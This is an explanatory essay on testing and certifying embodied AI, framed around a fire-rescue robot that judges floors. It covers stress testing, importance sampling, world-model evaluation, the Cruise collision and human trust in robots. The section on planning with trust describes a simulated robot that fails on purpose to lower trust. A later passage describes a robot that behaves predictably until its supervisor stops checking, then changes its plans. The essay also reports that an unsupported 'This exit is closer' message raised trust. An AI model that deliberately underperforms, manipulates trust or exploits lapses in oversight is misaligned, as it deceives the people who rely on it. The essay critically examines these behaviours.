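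*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method for finding the most likely route to a failure in simulation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. It gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. Lee used the method to find the most likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, without needing to know how the system worked inside.

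The most likely cause of failure may be a combination of ordinary events. Suppose a sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would make the rescue robot approve a weak floor. Smoke over a sagging corner and a thick rug under the robot's foot might together have the same effect. If each has a probability of 1 in 50 and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 2,500, so the engineers should worry about this pair before the sensor fault.

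Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit for every other individual failure. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. If the most likely route to failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others that are nearly as likely could bring the total close to 1 in 100. The search may also miss the most likely route. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to produce crashes the car could not have avoided and to rediscover the same types of failure. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

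### From hard tests to a real failure rate

A search that deliberately makes a robot fail doesn't show how often it will fail in use. Importance sampling, a statistical method, can correct for the difficulty of the tests. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. For n tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure therefore counts for less if the testers made its scenario more common than it really is.

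Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 real missions, a burst pipe has cooled the floor from above while the joists burn underneath. The testers simulate 1,000 missions and include a burst pipe in half of them. The robot fails in 100 of those 500 missions and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. In 1,000 ordinary missions, the testers would probably have seen a burst pipe once or not at all.

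If the robot also fails once in a house without a burst pipe, that failure has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and raises the estimate from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 455. An estimate is unreliable when one heavily weighted failure can change it this much, and it may look precise until such a failure occurs.

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that assesses industrial risks, describes a partial remedy, which is to reserve some of the tests for scenarios drawn at their natural frequency. If a fifth of the tests are of this kind, no weight can exceed 5. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), whose research the article explains, used the method to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen level of confidence. In simulations of one car following another and of a drone holding its height, their estimates varied less than those from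 ordinary random testing.

DNV says the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the testers have the right probabilities for real use. If burst pipes actually occur in one mission in 100, the robot's failure rate is ten times the estimate. Traffic engineers can get such probabilities from recordings of millions of ordinary journeys, but a fire service has no comparable recordings of burning houses. If the testers assign zero probability to a condition that can occur and make the robot fail, the estimate leaves out those failures, however many tests they run.

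### Accelerated tests of driverless cars

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is an influential use of this method. The researchers trained the simulated cars around a driverless car to choose when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, so they trained the simulated cars only on those moments and discarded more than 99% of the data.

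In a test on a two-lane highway, the driverless car crashed about 20,000 times as often among these aggressive cars as in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the natural one, and Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million to reach the same precision. They also put a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, where 156 tests were enough on one and 117 on the other. However, one way of training the surrounding cars led to an underestimate of the crash rate, even though crashes had become more frequent during training. The tests varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, not conditions such as the weather.

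Several of the same researchers have since tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, more broadly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tested it on 14 basic skills, like those in a human driving test. They graded most situations by difficulty. For example, they graded cut-ins by comparing the braking needed to avoid a crash with how hard human drivers had braked in recorded cut-ins. A single collision meant failing the skill. In simulation, Autoware passed six of the 14. It collided in about 3% of its unprotected left turns and in 79% of the runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

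Liu and colleagues then ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, which took 936 hours of computing. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. At a small roundabout, the car got stuck if another vehicle edged in at a particular position relative to it. Autoware's developers fixed this fault when they heard about it. At a junction, the car stopped for a vehicle facing a red light because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

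The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. But Autoware was given the exact positions of everything around it, so it didn't have to work them out from its sensors. The test therefore measured its decisions when it had perfect information, whereas the rescue robot's main difficulty is working out what state the floor is in. Autoware may also perform much worse than commercial systems such as Waymo's.

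The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), cites a finding that over 90% of driverless crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but it doesn't show that ordinary conditions are as dangerous as unusual ones. If, for example, 98% of driving were ordinary and accounted for 90% of crashes, the crash rate in the other 2% would be more than five times as high.

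Training a system to avoid a failure that a search found can make it fail in another situation. Henry Liu calls this the "seesaw problem" in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). His team improved a car's safety performance by 90% in tests by training it on near misses as well as crashes. A system that improves by 90% on average could still have a new weakness, so engineers need to repeat the search after each change. Lee describes a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit comparing old and new software.

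### Testing robots inside generated video

A robot that handles objects needs a simulator that predicts what happens when things touch. Engineers can build one from the equations of physics, but they have to model every object and surface. Researchers increasingly use world models instead. These are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement.

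*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested robot policies in generated video. The policy received an image and chose a movement, and a version of the video generator Veo produced the next images. People then judged from an eight-second video whether the robot had succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks.

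One of the two usual measures of agreement between simulated and real success rates is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line. Three policies that succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in reality, and 20%, 30% and 40% in simulation, have a correlation of 1 even though every simulated rate is 30 points too low.

The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, shows how badly the simulator misorders policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other with which the simulator has swapped it. It then averages these differences across all the policies, so zero means that the whole order is right. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps the best two, the differences are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and the average is about 0.07.

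Google DeepMind's simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their real success rates. Other world models have also ranked policies well. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 and a rank violation of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. But the model in the second paper received the policy's whole sequence of actions. This makes the comparison easier, because the policy never reacts to generated images, so an error in an early image can't change its later actions.

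The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that predicted rates don't always match real ones and recommends using the results mainly to rank policies. But another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images.

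World models can also make a robot look better than it is. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models generated successful endings for failed grasps, most noticeably for policies that seldom succeeded. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from about 13 percentage points to 7, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. Scoring the videos can add further error. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that the AI model it used for scoring was more lenient than people and sometimes gave high marks when almost nothing in the scene had changed.

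A simulator can predict how often a robot fails without reproducing how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared failures in seven world models with those in conventional simulators and on a humanoid robot. In one example, the robot grasped a cloth and dropped it, but the world model showed it reaching for the basket instead. Both count as failures, but an engineer who saw only the world model's video would try to fix the wrong fault.

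Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded less often in the second, for instance because someone had moved the basket. In one set of tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change. This is a serious weakness for judging the limits of a robot's competence, because a policy can look ready for use when a small change would make it fail.

World models are more useful for finding dangerous behaviour that testers can then confirm in reality. Google DeepMind's team generated scenes containing hazards. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. The team repeated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way. A generated video in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence, especially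 for the burnt floor, because Google DeepMind and *RoboWorld* both report difficulty simulating contact between objects, and a video of the boards shows little about the joists.

### New objects and surroundings

In the same tests, the Google DeepMind team changed one thing at a time in a familiar task to see how well its best general-purpose policy performed in real scenes. Adding an unfamiliar soft toy, small or large, reduced success least. Laying a coloured cloth behind the objects reduced it more, and asking the robot to handle a new object reduced it most. The simulator predicted these effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. All five policies that the team tested on new objects had low success rates.

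The policy often failed by defaulting to a familiar object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it moved towards a banana, the object in the original task. A rescue robot might make a similar mistake by treating an unfamiliar floor as if it were the most similar one in its training data.

These are modest changes compared with moving to a new building. The team also reworded instructions, misspelled them and gave them in another language, but it mixed these variations into its tests of familiar conditions and did not measure their effect separately. Other policies have shown very large drops in performance. The needle-handling policy in *SurgVIL* nearly always failed when pig tissue replaced the practice pad. The navigation robot DualVLN reached its goal in most runs in unfamiliar simulated buildings, but in far fewer when people were walking along the route. A robot that copes fairly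 well with new rooms can therefore still have trouble when something else changes.

Testing one change at a time also doesn't show what happens when several occur together, and a fire could easily alter the light, the smoke, the furniture and the floor at once.

### The Cruise collision

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 met such a combination. She was crossing against the signal and had stopped in traffic when a human driver knocked her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi finally stopped with a rear wheel on her legs, and she survived with severe injuries.

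In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Philip Koopman analyses the collision using an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned, and describes several failures to interpret the scene. The software did not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her after that impact. When it started to move again, it did not account for having just run over someone, presumably a pedestrian. The software had relevant information at each stage but did not connect it into one sequence of events.

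According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre that designers had intended to move the car to a place where it posed less risk. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions. A tester could check separately that a car brakes for pedestrians and that it pulls over after a crash, and still miss the danger of pulling over with a pedestrian underneath.

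Cruise could have prevented the dragging without foreseeing the whole sequence. Koopman suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car could have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking the road needlessly, but it would cover many crashes that no tester had imagined. A similar rule is harder to find for the rescue robot, because stopping on a weak floor can also be dangerous.

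### What tests can't bound, and what monitoring adds

A test can limit the failure rate only for the conditions it represents. Let p be the highest failure rate that is compatible with the test results, and u the share of real missions in conditions that the test left out. If the robot failed in all of those missions, its overall failure rate could be as high as

(1 − u)p + u.

With p at 1 in 1,000 and u at 1 in 100, this limit is about 1.1%. If extra testing reduces p to 1 in 10,000, the limit falls only to 1.01%, because more tests of the same kind don't change u.

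Engineers can't find u from the test, because they would have to know what they had left out. The value of u can also change after the robot enters service. Builders might adopt a new type of joist, or fire crews might start searching houses they would once have considered too dangerous, because they now have a robot to check the floors.

Monitoring can reveal some of these changes before the robot fails. If the fire service classifies the floors its robot meets, it may discover after a few missions that 60% are ambiguous instead of 5%. It can then estimate that the robot will probably be right about 81% of the time.

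Records from real missions also give a rough idea of how often new conditions appear. Suppose a fire service sorts its first 200 missions by type of building and fire, and 12 types have occurred only once. A statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed estimates the chance that the next mission will be of an entirely new type at about 12 in 200, or 6%. The estimate assumes that the mix of missions stays the same, and it does not predict how the robot will perform in the new type.

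Near misses are another source of evidence. Liu says they occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated driving tests. A rescue robot could record every board that sank almost far enough to count as a collapse. After a fire, crews could also load some of the floors that the robot had rejected, where it was safe, to learn how often it had closed off a usable route.

In a March 2026 statement on its research paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, DNV argues that assessing an AI system once, before release, is not enough, because the system isn't a fixed, predictable component. DNV's summary of *AssuranceOps* (2026) adds that monitoring for changes in data and performance is not enough either where mistakes have serious consequences. Monitoring may detect a new kind of failure only after it has hurt someone.

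It also helps only if the information reaches people who can act on it. Koopman reports that the contractors who assisted Cruise's cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for themselves early the next morning, and the company then failed to volunteer the information.

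## Whether people's trust follows the robot's competence

Even if monitoring gives the operator a good estimate of how often the robot is wrong, she still has to decide whether to follow it across this floor. How much good or harm the robot does depends partly on whether people accept its right verdicts and refuse its wrong ones. Experimenters have therefore studied whether people trust competent robots more than incompetent ones, and whether they follow robots at the right times.

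### Following good advice and refusing bad

Suppose the robot judges 100 floors safe or unsafe and gets 80 right. A rescuer rejects 5 of the 80 right verdicts (about 6%) and follows 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75%). Overall, she follows the robot 90% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, so the averages suggest only slight overtrust.

The table compares her with two colleagues who follow the robot exactly as often as it is right. Anyone who rejects a verdict acts on the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong verdict leads to the right decision.

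| Rescuer | Right verdicts followed (of 80) | Wrong verdicts followed (of 20) | Verdicts followed overall | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 15 | 90 | 80 |
| Second | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Third | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

The second rescuer follows 80% of the robot's good advice and 80% of its bad advice, as she would if she chose at random, although she seems perfectly calibrated. The third has the same average reliance but catches most of the robot's errors, and she makes 24 more right decisions than the second. The first rescuer makes 80 right decisions, the same number she would have made by following every verdict, so her refusals gain her nothing.

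Following bad advice can be a sign of automation bias, a tendency to give an automated aid more authority than other sources of advice. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a critical situation, as when an officer overlooks smoke from a basement because the robot raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine without considering the other evidence, as when the officer sees the smoke but sends the stretcher party across the floor because the robot approved it. Experts make these errors too. The review cites specialists who misplaced their trust in diagnostic software, and pilots who blamed their own failures to monitor on excessive trust in the autopilot.

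### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. Jian and colleagues developed a widely used 12-item questionnaire from words that people associated with trust. But its items are about automation in general, and Lewis and colleagues think it measures people's readiness to trust machines rather than their trust in a particular one. In one comparison, changing a system's reliability did not affect scores on this questionnaire but significantly changed scores on others.

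That comparison came from research on a rival questionnaire, Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale. Its 40 items are specifically about robots and cover capability, behaviour, task and appearance. Its scores do change with the robot's reliability, although the validation included only 21 people. Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a robot's ability from trust in moral qualities such as sincerity, which a single overall score would combine.

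All questionnaires interrupt the task, so researchers usually give them afterwards. The answers then can't show how much a rescuer trusted the robot at the moment it was wrong.

Researchers can instead observe whether people follow the robot, check its work or take over. For example, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people choose whether to use a robot's guidance through a virtual maze. However, behaviour doesn't reveal people's reasons, and a rescuer may follow a robot she distrusts because she is too busy to check its verdict. Lewis and colleagues report that people over-rely on automation when their workload is high. Checking can also be hard to observe, because it may be just a glance at the thermal image.

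Researchers have tried to infer trust from brain activity, skin conductance and eye movements, which physiological sensors can record continuously without interrupting anyone. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) describes a system that combined facial expressions, voice and heart rate with people's own reports to sort trust into three levels. But Guo and Yang (2020) warn in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* that physiological sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. A rescuer's heart rate would also rise in a burning house, whether or not she trusted the robot.

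### Reliability and the timing of failures

The best-known summary of what drives trust in robots is a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. According to Rezaei Khavas and colleagues, it found that the robot's characteristics, including its performance, affected trust most, followed by the task and environment, and then the characteristics of the person. Hancock's team later added training and design to its model.

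This is fairly good news, because it suggests that people respond to how well a robot works. Individual differences may still matter, though. In the data that Guo and Yang analysed, 4 of 39 people reported very low trust almost throughout 100 trials, and an average across everyone would hide them.

Gabrecht (2016), in *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, studied trust in robots that search collapsed buildings. Reliability was again the strongest influence on trust, but people missed more of the robot's errors when the task was complex. Gabrecht suggests that these missed errors could explain why people sometimes fail to tell a more reliable robot from a less reliable one. Only a robot that was 97% reliable on average did significantly better than one driven by hand.

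The timing of a robot's failures also affects people's trust. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, an operator watched through a robot's camera as it drove between boxes with labels such as "turn right". The operator could take over at any time. The robot seemed to read codes on the labels but actually followed a planned route, so the experimenters could stage a misreading at any point.

Accounts of the results conflict on when failures reduce trust most. Lewis and colleagues report that in the first experiment, trust fell most when the robot became unreliable in the middle or at the end of a run. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) cites Desai's work as showing that early failures reduce trust far more than later ones. The difference may come from when the experimenters measured trust. In the first experiment, people completed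 a survey after the run, whereas in later ones they pressed buttons during the run to report changes in their trust.

For example, suppose an operator's trust is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a failure reduces it to 0.4, and it then recovers by 0.04 a minute. In a ten-minute run, a failure after one minute leaves her final trust at 0.76 and her average trust at 0.60. A failure after nine minutes leaves her final trust at 0.44 and her average at 0.76. The late failure would therefore look worse in a survey at the end of the run, but the early one would look worse if trust were measured continuously and averaged.

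In either case, the operator's trust depends on something unrelated to the robot's competence. Two identical robots could each misjudge one floor in twenty, and operators could trust one of them less for the rest of the mission because it happened to make a mistake in its first demonstration.

### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people follow a robot to a room in a real building and then staged a fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). The robot had just guided half of them badly. A hidden researcher controlled it, and in some cases it went into the wrong room and circled twice, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

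While each participant was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the participant had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot.

The exact 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 26 is 87% to 100%. For the 13 participants who had seen the robot err, the lower limit is still 75%, so sampling error is not the main weakness of this result.

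The researchers also tried other kinds of failure. An experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down, and for others the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World quotes Robinette as saying that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. By subtraction, 11 of the 16 people in these extra trials followed it.

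They may not all have been overtrusting the robot. The familiar way out led through smoke, and the robot was pointing to another exit, so following it could have been sensible. Following it towards a blocked, dark room is harder to defend. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. They may also have been polite or, as young university students, unusually trusting of technology. The researchers also suggested that the robot had become an authority figure.

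The same group got different results online. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), a robot led people through a simulated office to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. When a fire alarm then sounded, 71% followed the robot that had taken the direct route and 24% followed the other one. In earlier simulations, people's stated trust had also correlated strongly with whether they followed the robot (0.745). Lewis and colleagues report that the two were uncorrelated in the real building, where even people who rated the robot poorly followed it. A questionnaire that predicts behaviour in a simulation may therefore fail to predict it in a real, smoke-filled building.

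Other people's behaviour also affects whether someone follows a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports simulations in which groups of people ran towards a different exit from the one the robot indicated, and most participants followed the crowd. Similarly, if the first rescuer steps onto the living-room floor, the others may follow because they trust him rather than the robot.

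The evacuation result has nevertheless influenced designers. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, along with legal and ethical concerns, as a reason to have robots keep out of the way in an evacuation instead of guiding people. This avoids the danger of a robot leading people the wrong way, but loses the benefit of a good guide. Keeping out of the way isn't an option in the burnt house, where the operator needs the robot's judgement about the floor.

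### How a model updates its estimate of trust

If a robot could estimate how much its operator trusts it, it might be able to correct her when her trust is too high or too low. Guo and Yang developed a model that does this from the robot's record of successes and failures. It represents a person's trust by two numbers, α for good experience and β for bad. The estimate of trust is

α / (α + β).

The model adds a fixed amount wˢ to α after each success and wᶠ to β after each failure. Most people react more strongly to failures, so wᶠ is usually larger.

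A rescuer who starts with α = 3 and β = 1 has a trust of 0.75. Suppose wˢ is 1 and wᶠ is 2. If the robot's first verdict is right, α becomes 4 and her trust rises to 4/5, or 0.80. If it is wrong, β becomes 3 and her trust falls to 3/6, or 0.50. If the robot instead starts with 20 correct verdicts in a row, her trust reaches 23/24, or 0.96, and a failure then reduces it only to 23/26, or 0.88. Trust in this model therefore becomes more stable with experience.

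If the robot's reliability stays at r, her trust eventually settles at

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ).

For a robot that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Her trust equals the robot's reliability only if successes and failures have the same weight. The gap between 0.67 and 0.8 doesn't prove that she trusts the robot too little, because a trust rating of 0.67 is not a prediction that the robot will be right 67% of the time.

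Guo and Yang tested the model on data from the 39 people mentioned earlier, who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. When the model used ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but the researchers had removed some of the behavioural information those models normally use.

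The model worked well for people whose trust changed with the drones' performance and then settled, but less well for those whose trust kept fluctuating. A third type almost never trusted the drones. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also found three types among people using an automated threat detector. A fire service could therefore expect different officers to respond differently to the same robot with the same record.

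More recent versions update the trust estimate during a task rather than after it. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), estimated trust fell while a robot was approaching an obstacle too quickly, even though the robot later completed the task. The fitted weights were 3.79 for good performance and 4.54 for bad performance.

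These models assume that people see how the robot performs. Guo and Yang also assume that the result is available immediately and that the robot's ability doesn't change. If nobody steps on a floor that the robot has rejected, nobody learns whether it was right, so α and β don't change. A person's trust could stay high or low for years with no evidence to correct it.

### Planning with trust

Chen and colleagues used estimates of trust to decide what a robot should do next. A person and a robot arm cleared three bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself.

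| Object | Points if the robot succeeds | Points if it fails | Points if the person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Let b be the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed. Letting the robot continue with the glass is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) points on average, which is positive only if b is above 75%. For the can, b must be above 67%. She loses nothing by letting the robot try a bottle, so she has little reason to intervene even if she distrusts it.

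The robot can't observe trust directly, so it assigns a probability to each of seven levels and updates these probabilities from what the person does. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two levels, high and low, and the robot starts by giving each a probability of 50%. In its model, a person with high trust lets it take the can 90% of the time, and a person with low trust does so 40% of the time. If the person lets it take the can, the probability that their trust is high rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. The robot then compares possible sequences of actions by their expected points, accounting for how each success or failure would change the person's trust.

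The best sequence was to move the bottles first, so that the person could see the robot succeed, and leave the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared a trust-aware robot, which used this sequence, with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher, both with 201 people online and with 20 in person. People took the glass from the trust-aware robot 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so it deserved the extra trust.

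The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot continue would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person should take over. If she had let the robot take the can, the plan with the highest expected score was for the robot to fail with the bottles on purpose, so that she would trust it less by the time it reached for the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

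The result is a good argument against maximising trust, but deliberate failure is a poor way to correct excessive trust. The person would wrongly conclude that the robot couldn't handle bottles. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because their arm couldn't speak. A rescue robot could tell the operator that it was likely to misjudge this floor, without adding false failures to its record.

### Trust that the robot has not earned

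A robot can also raise trust without becoming more competent. In the online evacuation study, Robinette and colleagues tested several ways for the robot that had taken the roundabout route to regain people's trust. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference just after the mistake, but either one led people to follow the robot during the emergency about as often as they followed a robot that had made no mistake, if the robot gave it at that point.

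A third message, "This exit is closer", also worked, although the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants did not check. None of these messages was evidence that the robot had become a better guide. Designers of rescue-robot interfaces should be wary of adding an apology just before the robot gives its next verdict, because the apology would have the most influence then.

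The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers excluded people who couldn't later identify the message they had seen, about 29% of the participants remaining at that stage. The groups that saw no message weren't checked this way, so the people left in the message groups were probably more attentive, which could account for some of the difference between the groups.

Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, describe a subtler way for a robot to gain trust it may not deserve. Their robot behaves predictably or explains itself while its supervisor's trust is low. When her trust has risen, it can switch to more efficient plans that would have surprised her earlier, because in their model she now watches and intervenes less.

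This saves effort if the robot is right, but the model assumes that the robot understands the task correctly, which could be false in the burnt house. A robot might earn the operator's trust on ten easy floors by doing what she expected, then make its first unusual decision on a dangerous floor after she had stopped checking.

### What explanations and stated uncertainty do

Explanations tend to increase trust, but their effect on decisions is less consistent. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going another way. This improves their decisions only if the robot's route is better than the crowd's.

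In Gabrecht's experiments, people considered a robot more competent and efficient when it explained itself, but their teams performed no better. Lewis and colleagues describe another experiment in which explanations increased trust only when the robot was reliable, and again did not improve performance. However, Chen and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which explanations improved both trust and performance.

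These results may conflict because explanations differ in what they let people check. "The floor is safe because the boards are sound" only repeats the verdict with more confidence. "The boards sank 1 centimetre under 50 kilograms" gives a fire officer a test load to compare with the weight of the stretcher party. That comparison could help her reject a wrong verdict, which the first explanation would probably make her more likely to follow.

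Evidence on stated uncertainty is somewhat more encouraging. In the crater experiment by Conlon and colleagues, accurate confidence reports reduced failures but had little effect on stated trust. In a study described by Lewis and colleagues, people watching a simulated robot move across a map trusted it more when the map showed the terrain than when it showed only a status icon, whether or not the terrain map also showed uncertainty and the robot's projected path. Some studies have also found that failures need not reduce trust in a machine if people know about its faults beforehand.

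A fire service could use this result by telling crews which floors the robot judges badly. A general warning that it "may make mistakes" would be less useful, because it could lower trust equally on every floor. The first rescuer in the earlier table would benefit from a general warning only if it made her refuse more bad advice than good.

Most of these experiments predate robots that can produce fluent explanations on demand, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond to a robot that could give a plausible reason for any verdict, including a wrong one.

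### Trust in ability and trust in intention

A person can trust a robot's skill but not its intention, meaning what its software aims to achieve and how much risk it accepts. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested this difference online with 400 people, who could let a simulated drone choose where to search or give up points to choose for it.

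Some drones were more capable than others. In rain, for example, a capable drone succeeded 83% of the time and a less capable one never did. The drones also differed in whether they accepted a greater risk of failure to go for more targets. After five searches, participants decided whether to delegate two new tasks. One was mapping, which needed the same ability as searching but different priorities. The other was firefighting, which needed a different ability but involved the same choice between risk and reward.

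People's overall trust was not enough to predict whether they would delegate. Their decisions also depended on what they thought the drone could do and was trying to do. Half of them believed another person was controlling the drone, although the same software made the choices for both groups. This half reported significantly higher trust but did not always delegate more.

Two robots might both correctly estimate that a floor in the burnt house has a 5% chance of collapse. One approves anything below 10% and the other anything below 1%, so they give opposite verdicts. If the operator outside knows only that both estimate accurately, she can't tell which verdict to follow. Knowing how much risk each robot accepts would help her choose, but even thorough accuracy tests don't measure that. Similarly, the military medics in DARPA's In the Moment programme preferred software that shared their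 priorities.

### From volunteers to fire crews

Few of the people in these experiments resembled a fire crew. Most volunteers in the evacuation study were college students, and those in Guo and Yang's data had an average age of 24. The online participants typically earned a few dollars and lost points for wrong decisions. An on-screen message that they would not survive a fire does not put people under the same pressure as heat and smoke.

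Real danger could make people rely on a robot more or less. Lewis and colleagues report that people are more reluctant to use automation when bad consequences are likely, and slower to return to it after losing trust. But they also report more over-reliance under heavy workload, and a rescue involves both danger and heavy workload. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls physical evacuation experiments "a daunting task" and describes a virtual-reality system as an alternative. Virtual reality may make the scene more convincing, but participants will still know they are safe.

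The experiments are therefore better evidence that overtrust can happen than of how often it would happen in a fire service. The service could measure this by testing its own crews on training floors whose condition the instructors know, and counting how often the crews reject the robot's correct verdicts and follow its wrong ones.

If the robot is right 95% of the time, 100 exercises will include only about five wrong verdicts. If a crew follows four of them, its true rate of following wrong verdicts could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Instructors could make half the verdicts wrong to get a better estimate, but the crew would soon learn to distrust the robot, and the test would underestimate how readily they would follow a rare error. A better design would use 50 crews and give each of them 20 verdicts, with one wrong verdict near the end. This would provide 50 chances to observe overtrust,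 and each crew would still see a robot that was right 95% of the time.

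## What evidence is enough to certify a robot's judgement

A fire service that had load-tested hundreds of burnt floors, checked the robot's plans and tested its own crews would still have to decide whether to put the robot into service. Each kind of evidence is relevant to only part of that decision, so a certifier has to weigh all of it together. The methods certifiers have long used for aircraft and trains are poorly suited to this.

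### What classical certification assumes

Engineers who certify a landing-gear controller start from its requirements, such as lowering the wheels within a set time of the pilot's command. They trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to a test that checks it. They also look for software that can't be traced to a requirement. If every test passes, the certificate is good evidence that the controller will work in service, because the requirements cover what it should do and the engineers tested the same controller that is in use.

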